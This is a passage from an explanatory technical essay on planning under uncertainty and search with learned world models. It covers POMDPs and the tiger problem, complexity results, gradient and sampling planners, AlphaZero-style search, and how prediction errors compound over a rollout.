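Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The goal is the third square from the west, and the robot can tell only whether it is on that square. One move in ten goes in the opposite direction, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At first, the robot is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east, the predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and rescaling the others gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again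 and still does not see the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.74, which gives the robot a fairly good idea of where it is.

The belief contains everything in the agent's history that could help it choose. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an ordinary decision problem in which the belief is the state. But this problem is hard to solve because a belief over a thousand states consists of 999 independent numbers, each with any value from zero to one.

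### Two doors and a tiger

In the best-known POMDP, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen. It scores +10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 each time it listens. When it listens, it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After it opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

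If $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth $10p - 100(1-p)$, or $110p - 100$. The belief starts at 0.5. A growl from the left raises it to 0.85, and a second one raises it to

$$p = \frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

A growl from the right cancels one from the left, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

| Lead of left growls over right | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
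|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

One simple shortcut is to pick the most likely state and act as if it were certain. After a single growl from the left, a planner that does this opens the right-hand door and expects to gain 10. It loses 6.5 on average, because it has an 85% chance of winning 10 and a 15% chance of losing 100. It would not have chosen to listen in the first place, since it assumes it already knows where the tiger is.

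Listening doesn't move the tiger and earns no reward. It is valuable only because it helps the agent make a better choice later. The POMDP framework doesn't put such actions in a separate category, because actions generally both change the world and reveal something about it. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot uses up time when it stops to ask for directions, and that it can learn it is in a dead end by driving forward and crashing.

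The decision rule in Xing and colleagues' account of the perfect simulator picks the best fixed sequence of actions, and a fixed sequence cannot benefit from listening. "Listen, listen, open the right-hand door" opens the same door whatever the agent hears, so it is worth −47. Replanning after each observation is only a partial fix. In the original game, a planner that compares fixed sequences does listen, but only because listening carries a smaller penalty than opening a door. If the game also offered a "wait" action with no penalty, this planner would wait forever, because it would never count the information from listening as a benefit that could justify the penalty of 1.

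If the game repeats indefinitely and later rewards count for less, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls. This takes 2.7 listens on average and earns about 4 per door opened. Waiting for a lead of three would earn about 5 per door, but less per move because it takes longer. When hearing is only 65% accurate, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the agent should wait for a lead of five. That takes about 15 listens per door, and the penalties for listening exceed the reward, so the agent loses on average whatever it does.

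### Counting the plans

A plan that reacts to observations has the shape of a tree. It specifies a first action, then an action for each possible observation, then an action for each observation that could follow that one, and so on. With two observations, a plan ten actions deep has $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1023$ points at which it must specify an action. With three actions to choose from at each point, the number of plans is

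$$3^{1023} \approx 10^{488}$$

There are only $3^{10}$, or 59,049, fixed sequences of ten actions. Nearly all of the increase comes from having to prepare a response to every possible history.

A planner can discard most of these trees. Let $V_p(s)$ be the expected reward from following plan $p$ when the true state is $s$. The value of the best plan at belief $b$ is then

$$V(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\, V_p(s)$$

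In the tiger problem, each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and $V$ is the highest line at each belief. The planner can drop any plan whose line is never the highest. With two moves left, this leaves five of the 27 plans. $V$ sags in the middle, where the agent is least sure, which also shows why information is worth giving up some reward for.

The planner can build its three-move plans from those five, which leaves $3 \times 5^2 = 75$ candidates instead of 2,187. But the exponent is the number of possible observations. If the agent could hear ten different sounds instead of two, five useful plans would produce $3 \times 5^{10}$ candidates, about 29 million, and a camera can produce far more than ten different images.

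### How hard is the worst case?

Complexity theory describes how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as $n^3$. Computer scientists usually call such an algorithm efficient. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk describe NP problems as those for which one can guess an answer and check it efficiently. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every other problem in the class.

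Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared how hard it is to plan with different amounts of information. The problem is in P when the agent sees the whole state, NP-complete when it sees nothing, and PSPACE-complete when it sees part of the state. Planning with partial information is harder in this sense than planning with none because an agent that sees nothing needs only a fixed list of actions, while one that sees part of the state needs a response to each history of observations.

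The PSPACE result assumes that the planner has the complete model as a set of tables, that the number of steps is not much larger than the size of those tables, and that the planner must find the exact best policy. Nobody has proved that some PSPACE problems lack efficient algorithms, but most researchers strongly believe it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation beforehand. In the worst case, even if a supercomputer worked out the policy over a year and it was then loaded onto a robot, the robot would still need too much memory or too much time for each decision.

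Settling for a good policy instead of the best one doesn't remove the difficulty. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that no efficient algorithm can find, for every POMDP, a policy guaranteed to earn at least some fixed fraction of the optimal reward, unless P equals PSPACE. Even when the search is restricted to policies that react only to the latest observation, no efficient algorithm can do this unless P equals NP. Like the 1987 result, these results measure a problem by the size of its tables. The tables for a physical scene are enormous, since thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states.

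Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem can become *undecidable*, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) review these results in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*. Whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability is undecidable, and Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that approximating the answer is undecidable too. Approximation does work when later rewards count for less, because a long enough finite plan then comes as close to the optimum as one likes.

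Asadi and colleagues study whether an agent can bring its chance of success as close to 100% as it likes. In their example, an agent that sees nothing can "wait" or "commit". Waiting may flip a hidden switch. Committing after the flip reaches the goal, but committing before it makes the goal unreachable. The longer the agent waits, the better its chances, though they never reach 100%. The question of whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to 100% is undecidable in general, but NP-complete if the agent's memory has a fixed size. Every real robot has a finite memory, so undecidability is less of a problem in practice. However, the best policy with a small memory may be much worse than the best policy overall.

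### When the observations are good enough

A worst-case result shows only that some POMDPs are hard. Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms will be both fast and close to optimal on many instances, but that there is no guarantee of this.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, noticed that in the simpler of the 1987 hardness proofs the agent receives no information at all about the hidden state. They asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Let $\mathbb{O}^{\top} b$ be the distribution of observations that an agent with belief $b$ should expect. A POMDP is *$\gamma$-observable* if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

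$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^{\top} b - \mathbb{O}^{\top} b' \rVert_1 \;\geq\; \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of that amount. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\gamma = 1/2$.

Under this condition, old mistakes fade. Suppose one agent starts with the correct belief and another starts by considering every state equally likely. If they then see the same observations, the expected difference between their beliefs after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\gamma^4)^t$ times the number of states. For $\gamma = 1/2$, that bound halves about every eleven steps. The agent can therefore plan from a window of recent observations and ignore the distant past. For $H$ steps and a permitted loss of $\varepsilon$, the planning time is at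 most

$$H\,\bigl(|\Omega|\,|A|\bigr)^{C \log(|S| H/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

where $C$ is a constant. This growth is *quasipolynomial*, which means that the exponent itself increases, but only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, a time of $n^{\log_2 n}$ comes to about $10^{30}$ steps and one of $2^n$ to about $10^{301}$. The theorem is a big improvement on the worst case, but no computer will take $10^{30}$ steps either. Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general, given a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

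Golowich and colleagues show that planning can still take exponential time even when the sensor can tell any two individual states apart, because it can give the same readings for a fifty-fifty mixture of two states as for a mixture of two others.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, later obtained a similar planning time under a weaker condition. A POMDP is *$\rho$-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state is. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the chance that at least one of the last 23 guesses was right is over 99%. If the agent knew which guess was right, it could work out its exact belief from the actions and observations since then. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possibility. Checking whether a POMDP is decodable is also easy, whereas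 calculating $\gamma$ is NP-hard in the worst case.

The tiger problem shows the difference between the two conditions. Just after the agent opens a door, the next growl is pure noise, so no $\gamma$ above zero works for that step. Guessing the tiger's side by coin toss is still right half the time, so the problem is decodable with $\rho = 1/2$.

A random guess at the state is correct with probability one over the number of states, so decodability helps only when a single observation narrows the possibilities to a few. An arm working under an unobstructed overhead camera plausibly meets this condition, as does a wheeled robot with a map and distinctive landmarks. A robot in a ten-storey building with identical floors is a borderline case, because a corridor that looks the same on every floor gives $\rho = 1/10$. Searching a hundred closed drawers for a key gives $1/100$, and ten independent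 yes-or-no facts that the camera doesn't show give $1/1024$. Golowich and colleagues note that engineers usually can't change how a system behaves but can often add better sensors. For example, adding a second camera behind the box may help the planner more than using a faster computer.

Practical planners mostly do without such guarantees and rely on sampling. The best-known example is POMCP (Silver and Veness, 2010, *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*), which represents the belief as a collection of possible states called particles. To choose an action, it repeatedly picks a particle at random, simulates one possible future from it, and records the result in a tree of histories. In these simulations, it favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. After taking the real action, it simulates the same action from randomly chosen particles and keeps the outcomes that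 produce the observation it received.

Silver and Veness report strong play by POMCP in a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states, too many to list in a table. POMCP can plan in such a large space because it examines only the states and histories that its simulations reach. Its choices approach the optimum as the number of simulations grows, provided that its belief state is correct, but the convergence proof doesn't establish how many simulations a hard problem needs.

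POMCP is better suited to games than to kitchens. In Pac-Man, the program has the exact rules, and observations are simple enough that a simulated one can match a real one exactly. Two camera images almost never match pixel for pixel, so a robot would have to weight each particle by how well it fits the real image. The robot would also need a simulator that models friction and mass accurately.

### What a camera can't show

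Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues argue in *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) that world models trained to predict observations have a structural problem with hidden quantities such as mass and viscosity. Two physical systems can look identical and still respond differently when a robot acts on them. A steel block may look like a painted wooden one until a ball hits it, and thick syrup in a glass may look like thin syrup until someone pours it. Training on more video of the same kind improves the predicted images but doesn't determine which system the robot is facing.

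One of their simulated scenes has a robot arm pushing a freestanding wall. Some elementary mechanics shows how much can depend on a number that no photograph contains. Let the wall have weight $W$ and thickness $d$, let $\mu$ be its coefficient of friction with the floor, and let the hand push slowly with force $F$ at height $z$. The wall slides once $F$ exceeds $\mu W$, and it tips once $Fz$ exceeds $Wd/2$. It will therefore tip before it slides if

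$$\mu > \frac{d}{2z}$$

For a wall 10 centimetres thick and a push 20 centimetres above the floor, the threshold friction coefficient is 0.25. The wall slides if the coefficient is 0.2 and falls over if it is 0.3. A planner that assumes the likelier value and ignores the other makes the same mistake as the agent that opens a door after one growl.

The arm can also gather information, the equivalent of listening, by pushing 4 centimetres above the floor. This is fairly safe because a push that low tips the wall only if the friction coefficient exceeds 1.25. The force needed to start the wall sliding is $\mu W$, so the arm can calculate the coefficient if it knows the weight. In a POMDP, friction is a part of the state that the camera doesn't show, and the belief update handles it like any other part. Thorpe and colleagues likewise recommend that a model estimate such quantities, track its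 uncertainty about them, or gather more information before answering.

Thorpe and colleagues tested three kinds of model on their scenes. Vision-language models often named the relevant physical effect but misjudged the point at which the outcome changes. Video generators produced coherent images in which contact or fluids behaved impossibly, and latent models produced plans that looked reasonable but could not work. They chose scenes in which appearance reveals very little, so these failures don't show how often the ambiguity matters in everyday tasks. Thorpe and colleagues accept that a system can often identify the hidden quantities if it has varied enough interaction with the objects or good prior knowledge of physics.

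Research on pushing objects across a table suggests that interaction data has limits too. *Latest Datasets and Technologies Presented in the Workshop on Grasping and Manipulation* (2016) describes "More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed", a dataset from an automated experiment by Yu, Rodriguez and Bauza Villalonga at MIT. An industrial robot pushed objects along precisely controlled paths while recording positions and forces. The researchers varied the surface, the object's shape, the point of contact, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push.

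Two pushes with those same six settings can leave the object in different places, partly because the settings don't include how its weight is spread over its underside. Suppose a box stands on two feet 10 centimetres apart, and its contents have shifted so that one foot carries 70% of the weight. Friction then acts as if it were concentrated 2 centimetres from the middle, towards that foot, so a push through the middle makes the box turn as well as slide. With two or three feet, the position of the centre of mass determines how much weight each foot carries. Under a flat base, the spread of weight also depends on slight unevenness in the box and the table.

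*A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) fitted a model to the MIT data for ten objects on three hard surfaces, using around 600 pairs of force and motion measurements in each case. More training data did not improve its predictions much. This version of the model was deterministic, so it gave one answer per push. The remaining error could come from its simplified physics as well as from unrecorded differences between pushes. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (2018) deals with two further complications, friction that depends on the direction of sliding and bias from how researchers collect the data.

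Planning is easier when a hidden quantity stays the same. A box's centre of mass doesn't move unless its contents do, so a robot arm can locate it with a few test pushes and use that estimate for every later push. Friction that varies across the table is harder to handle because what the arm learns in one spot may not hold a few centimetres away. The planner then has to treat part of each outcome as random and leave a margin for error, for example by keeping a cup well away from the table's edge.

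## Why is search over long action sequences so hard, and what shortens it?

Search is hard even without prediction errors or hidden state. A robot arm that has a perfect simulator and sees the complete state of the table still has to find a good sequence of actions, and even a movement of a few seconds has far too many possible sequences to try them all.

### Counting the sequences

A typical arm has seven joints. If each motor can push forwards, push backwards or do nothing, the arm has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible actions at any moment. If it chooses an action ten times a second, a ten-second movement consists of 100 choices, and the number of possible movements is

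$$2{,}187^{100} = 3^{700} \approx 10^{334}$$

Faster hardware barely helps, because a computer 2,187 times faster can search only one step further in the same time, and each step covers a tenth of a second of movement.

Splitting the task into segments helps much more, but ten segments are not enough. Suppose the ten seconds divide into ten independent segments, and the state the arm should reach at the end of each is already known. Each segment contains ten choices, so it has $3^{70}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{33}$, possible sequences. A computer that simulated a billion sequences per second would need about $8 \times 10^{16}$ years for one segment. With a known target after every second action, the whole search would shrink to $50 \times 2{,}187^2$, or about 240 million sequences, which is feasible. However, the planner would first need a way to find 50 correct intermediate states.

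These numbers overstate the difficulty in one respect, because many sequences lead to the same state and a planner can merge them. Describing the arm by seven joint angles and seven speeds, with 100 possible values each, gives $10^{28}$ states. That is far fewer than $10^{334}$ but still too many to list, and the count leaves out everything on the table.

### What is provably hard

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning with a full view of the state is in P, but they measured a problem by the size of its tables. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them. Their example is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Five locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts give 400 states, and ten more yes-or-no facts would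 give 409,600.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyzes STRIPS, a classic planning language in which a state is a list of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The planner knows the starting state and every rule, and nothing happens by chance. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is still PSPACE-complete in the length of the problem's description, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions.

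Search is hard partly because plans can be very long. With $n$ true-or-false facts there are $2^n$ states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. A planner can still check whether a plan exists without using much memory. It picks a candidate halfway state, then checks whether that state can be reached from the start and the goal can be reached from it, splitting each half in the same way. For a plan of 1,000 steps, it needs to store only about ten halfway states at a time. But at every level it may have to try every state as the halfway point, so the search can take exponential time.

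Some restricted problems are much easier. Planning takes polynomial time if every action requires only that certain facts be true and changes a single fact. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, qualifies. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the target stacks from the bottom up. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard even in the blocks world, so a robot that can accept some unnecessary moves has a far easier problem.

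*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* helps explain why many planning problems are easier in practice than the worst case. Search time grows exponentially with a problem's *width*, which is roughly the number of facts that a planner has to track together. A hundred facts allow about $10^{30}$ states but only about 10,000 pairs, so a problem of width 2 needs far less search than one that requires tracking every fact together. Many standard test problems have a small width when the goal is a single fact. Goals that combine several facts may have a larger width, so the paper's method splits them into subgoals.

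STRIPS assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) describes a method for uncertain outcomes whose running time does not depend on the number of states. The planner needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state. From the current state, it simulates each of the $k$ actions $C$ times, then does the same from each resulting state until it is $H$ steps ahead. It then works backwards, averaging over the random outcomes and choosing the best action at each point. $C$ can stay the same however many states exist, because the planner needs only a good estimate of an average, not the full distribution of outcomes.

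With $k$ actions, $C$ samples per action and a search depth of $H$, the planner makes about $(kC)^H$ calls to the simulator. Suppose there are two actions, each reward is at most 1, rewards shrink by 10% per step, and the planner may fall short of the best total by 1 point out of a possible 10. The theorem's formulas then require a depth of 79 steps and about 55 billion samples per action, or about $10^{872}$ simulator calls. A practical version would use far fewer, but the number would still grow exponentially with $H$. Kearns and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable, using a tree with two choices per step in which a single randomly chosen path ends in a reward. Thirty steps give about a billion paths, and with no information about which one is right, a planner has to try half of them on average.

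### Sampling when nearby plans have similar results

Reaching for a cup is easier than searching that tree because moving the hand slightly closer to the cup usually improves the score slightly. A planner can therefore use a poor plan to work out which way to change it.

The cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2's planner uses, relies on this. In each round, it draws candidate plans from a set of bell curves and refits the curves to the best plans. V-JEPA 2's planner evaluates 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 plans in total.

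Search gets harder as plans get longer because the correction to each number in the plan shrinks relative to sampling error. Suppose a plan consists of $d$ numbers, such as one torque per joint per step, and the planner samples each number from its own bell curve. Every number contributes equally and separately to the score, and the planner keeps the best 80 of 800 candidates. In one round, the mean of each number moves in the right direction by about $1.75/\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations. For a single action of a seven-joint arm, the mean moves by 0.66. For 100 actions, $d$ is 700 and the mean moves by only 0.07. Chance alone shifts the average of 80 candidates by about 0.11, so the error in each correction is larger than the correction. The planner can compensate with more candidates, but each one takes 100 steps to simulate instead of one.

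### Following the slope

If the world model is a neural network, the planner can use *gradient descent*, repeatedly adjusting the whole plan in the direction that improves the score, just as Vonich and Hakim adjusted their starting weather states.

Search over long action sequences is hard because an early action affects the goal only through every later prediction. In a simple system where the next state is $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$, the effect of the first action on the final state after $T$ steps is $A^{T-1} B$. If $A$ stretches one direction by 10% per step and shrinks another by 10%, then over 50 steps the first action's effect grows about 107-fold in one direction and falls to 0.6% in the other. The two effects then differ by a factor of almost 20,000, so an adjustment small enough for the first direction has almost no effect in the second.

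Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, introduce a planner called GRASP that tries to avoid this problem. Instead of rolling the model forward from the start, GRASP guesses all the intermediate states as well as the actions and adjusts them together. Its loss is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(\bar{s}_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2 \;+\; w \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert F(\bar{s}_t, a_t) - g \rVert^2$$

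where $F$ is the world model, $g$ the goal and $w$ a fixed weight. The first sum penalises guessed states that do not follow from one another, and the second pulls every predicted state towards the goal. Because each term covers a single step, the planner can compute them all in parallel. It also adds random noise to the guessed states, since otherwise they tend to settle on a straight line to the goal that passes through walls.

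The bar over $s_t$ means that the planner treats this state as fixed when it calculates slopes. Otherwise, it can exploit flaws in the model. Psenka and colleagues found that slightly changing the numbers in some states far from the goal made the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in one step without acting.

The table gives the percentage of the planner's plans that succeeded on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Each setting had 500 trials.

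| Planning horizon (steps) | Cross-entropy method | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| 30 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 43.4 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

Psenka and colleagues judged success inside the same learned model that the planners used, so the results don't show whether the plans would work in the original task. Errors in the model also can't explain the failures, so the experiment comes close to assuming a perfect simulator. Even then, the best planner failed nine times out of ten at 80 steps. GRASP's clearest advantage is speed. At 50 steps, its successful plans took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 96 for the cross-entropy method.

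GRASP still depends on ordinary rollouts. Every 100 rounds it takes a few steps of plain gradient descent through the full sequence. When Psenka and colleagues removed these steps, success at a horizon of 40 fell from 59% to 1.6%.

Another approach is to make the model's gradients more useful for planning. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes training the model further on deliberately perturbed inputs, which makes scores change more smoothly as actions change. Gradient-based planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on six simulated tasks in a tenth of the time.

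Smoothing can't help much when the physical system itself responds abruptly. In the pinball game, errors grow at least fivefold per bounce, so after 12 bounces an error in the ball's starting position is at least 244 million times as large. The slope is accurate only for changes smaller than an atom. With any larger change, the ball hits different disks, and the slope doesn't predict where it will end up.

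Gradient descent can also stall before contact. While a hand is still a centimetre away from a box, moving it slightly closer does not move the box, so if the score depends only on the box, its slope is zero. Once the hand touches the box, a slightly higher push can tip it over instead of sliding it. The cross-entropy method copes better before contact because some of its random candidates may reach the box, but it is much less likely to find a plan that needs several precise contacts in a row.

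### Learning where to look

A search that considers $b$ actions at each of $H$ steps has $b^H$ possible sequences, so reducing either $b$ or $H$ saves work. A learned policy reduces $b$ by proposing a few promising actions. A *value function*, which estimates how good a state is without simulating what follows, reduces $H$. Kearns and colleagues mention that their own method could use a value function; otherwise, it assigns a value of zero to the states at the bottom of its tree.

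DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, uses a policy and a value function to play chess, shogi and Go. A game of Go has around 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly $10^{360}$ possible games. If the policy narrows each turn to five moves and the value function evaluates the position after ten turns, fewer than ten million sequences remain.

AlphaZero doesn't examine even that many. It builds a tree of positions one simulation at a time. In each simulation, it starts from the current position $s$ and repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

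$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the move in earlier simulations, $P$ is the probability that the policy gives it, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ controls how much to explore. A move therefore gets attention if it has done well, or if the policy favours it and the search has rarely tried it. On reaching a new position, the program asks its neural network for a value and for the probabilities of the next moves, and then updates the averages along the path. During training it ran 800 simulations per move and played against itself. The network learned to predict both the moves that the search preferred and the winner of the game. Better predictions made the next searches better, which in turn gave the network better examples to learn from.

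AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. Its successor MuZero, from 2019, learns a model to search with. The model predicts only the rewards, values and promising moves used in the search, without reproducing the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go and learned to play dozens of Atari video games.

Robot planners can use a learned policy to propose an action sequence and gradient steps to refine it. *Semantic World Models* (2025) uses this approach, which takes fewer rollouts than random sampling.

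### Lookahead in language-model agents

Tree search can also help language models choose their next step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts. They gave the agent a part of the network guaranteed to contain a correct path, and every move had a known result, so only the choice of moves could go wrong, as with the perfect simulator.

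The researchers compared four ways of choosing which link to follow. A step-by-step agent takes whichever link looks best now. Beam search keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by how good each step looks. A lookahead agent simulates a short way down each option. The researchers' method, FLARE, builds a search tree three steps deep, has the language model compare the resulting paths, and uses the scores to rate the first moves. It then makes only the best first move and searches again. The researchers also built traps, which are first moves that look best but lead somewhere bad.

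| Method | Correct answers on CWQ, a set of complex questions | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The accuracy figures are averages over eight combinations of language model and agent software. Beam search took the trap more often than the step-by-step agent did, so keeping more paths does not protect against a misleading ranking. FLARE has the language model propose a limited set of moves. Without this limit, it needed 61,000 tokens instead of 21,000 to reach about the same accuracy.

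Wang and colleagues conclude that better step-by-step reasoning can't replace planning. They prove that a score which ignores the future can lead an agent arbitrarily far from the best result. But the proof sets no limit on how misleading the score can be, whereas a well-trained score can reflect what tends to happen later. For example, in their own tests on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, a policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. The comparison on fact-linking questions used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models from 2024, so the gap between methods may be different for newer models.

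### From Go to a kitchen

The main difference between Go and a kitchen is how a program can learn a good policy and value function. The number of possible sequences can't explain why the kitchen is harder, because Go has more possible games than the arm has ten-second movements.

Every game of Go ends with a clear result, and the rules never change. A Go program can restart from an empty board and play tens of millions of games at computer speed. If a kitchen task took ten minutes, a single robot would need about 380 years for 20 million attempts, and someone would have to reset the kitchen each time. The robot's goal also changes from task to task. A value function trained to recognise progress towards a clean worktop can't be used to judge progress on an omelette unless it takes the goal as an input and has learned from many different goals.

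A single arm action also accomplishes much less than a Go move, which can decide whether a group of stones survives. Looking 20 moves ahead in Go often covers a complete local fight, while 20 arm actions cover two seconds, which may not be enough for the hand to reach the cup. A search like AlphaZero's would use nearly all of its computation to compare slightly different hand movements, so a kitchen robot needs larger units of action.

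### Skills and subgoals

Suppose a plan of $L$ steps, with $b$ possible actions at each step, splits into segments of $m$ steps that the planner can solve separately. The work falls from $b^L$ to $(L/m)\,b^m$, which grows linearly with $L$ when $m$ is fixed. The planner still needs to find the subgoals at which the segments end. In 1987 Richard Korf analysed how several levels of abstraction can do this, with a rough plan at the top and more detail at each level below. In the ideal case, search time becomes proportional to the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* shows that a hierarchy can make an exponential search linear, but under assumptions that are hard to guarantee in general.

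The calculation fails when subgoals interfere with one another. A robot that has to put a cup into a closed cupboard may pick up the cup first and then have to put it down to open the door. Korf (1985) gives the example of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, where every known solution method breaks up parts that are already correct. His solution was to learn *macro-operators*, fixed sequences of moves that a planner can use as single actions. A macro-operator for the cube puts the next piece into place and restores whatever it disturbed on the way.

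For a robot, the equivalent of a macro-operator is a skill such as "put this block on that one". Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) tested how much skills help in a simulated scene with a robot arm and six blocks, in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*. A policy network trained on demonstrations turns a label such as "stack block 1 on block 2" into a movement of about 13 seconds. The world model takes a single step to predict the scene at the end of that movement. The planner uses beam search, extending plans one skill at a time and keeping the 32 whose predicted scenes are closest to the goal. It then executes the first skill, observes the result and plans again.

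The test had 100 tasks at each level of difficulty, from tasks that need one skill to tasks that need 14. With labels, the planner solved 93% to 96% of the tasks at every level up to six skills. Its success rate then declined and was close to zero beyond 12.

A comparison planner used a similar world model trained on short arm commands, 38 of which make up one skill. It solved 1% of the one-skill tasks and none of the longer ones. A longer horizon or more computing time made no difference. Prediction errors may explain part of the failure, because this planner had to chain dozens of predictions where the other planner needed one.

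The labels came with hand-written rules stating which skills are possible in each situation and what they change. For instance, the arm can't move a block that has another on top of it. Removing these rules lowered the success rate by 10 to 47 percentage points, depending on the difficulty. The rules alone were not enough, since choosing possible skills at random solved nothing.

Another version of the system learned skills without labels, by working out from the demonstrations which object moved and where it went. It solved 92% of one-skill tasks, about as many as the labelled version, and kept between half and three quarters of its success on tasks of two to five skills. It still needed people to divide the demonstrations into complete skills.

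Matoses Gimenez and colleagues attribute the decline after six skills to the search, not the world model. In a 14-skill task, the model's predicted distance from the goal was between 7 and 20 for the best plan and about 300 for random plans, so its predictions could distinguish a good plan from a random one. The beam search discarded good plans early because moving a block out of the way doesn't bring the scene closer to the goal and may take it further away. Keeping 256 partial plans instead of 32 didn't help. In one 14-skill task, where the early moves reduced the distance soon enough, the planner succeeded in 87% of trials.

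A better ranking might therefore extend its range considerably. To grade the tasks, the researchers had already used exact search to find the shortest solution to each one, working only from a description of which block rests where. With six blocks and such simple rules, a computer can search every possible arrangement. The problem was this small because people had chosen the skills and written the rules. The resulting planner can rearrange blocks in ways that nobody demonstrated, but it can't plan a task that requires wiping the table, because it has no skill for that.

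## How far ahead can learned world models guide action?

A learned world model makes a small error in nearly every prediction, and the errors build up over a rollout. These errors would limit planning even for an agent that saw the whole state and searched well. But recent experiments suggest that many planners fail before their models' predictions become too inaccurate, because of how they score the rollouts.

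### How errors compound

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted state and the true one after $t$ steps. Two things contribute to the error at the next step. The model would make an error of up to $\varepsilon$ even if it started from the true state. It actually starts from a state that is off by $e_t$, and it can magnify that difference by a factor of up to $L$, its *sensitivity*. The new error is therefore at most

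$$e_{t+1} \leq L\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

If the starting state is exact, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1 + L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. Adding up the series gives a bound for $H$ steps:

$$e_H \leq \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

Suppose the one-step error is 1% of the typical size of the state and $L$ is 1.1. The bound is then 16% of that size after 10 steps. After 50 steps it is 11.6 times that size, which is too large to guarantee a useful prediction.

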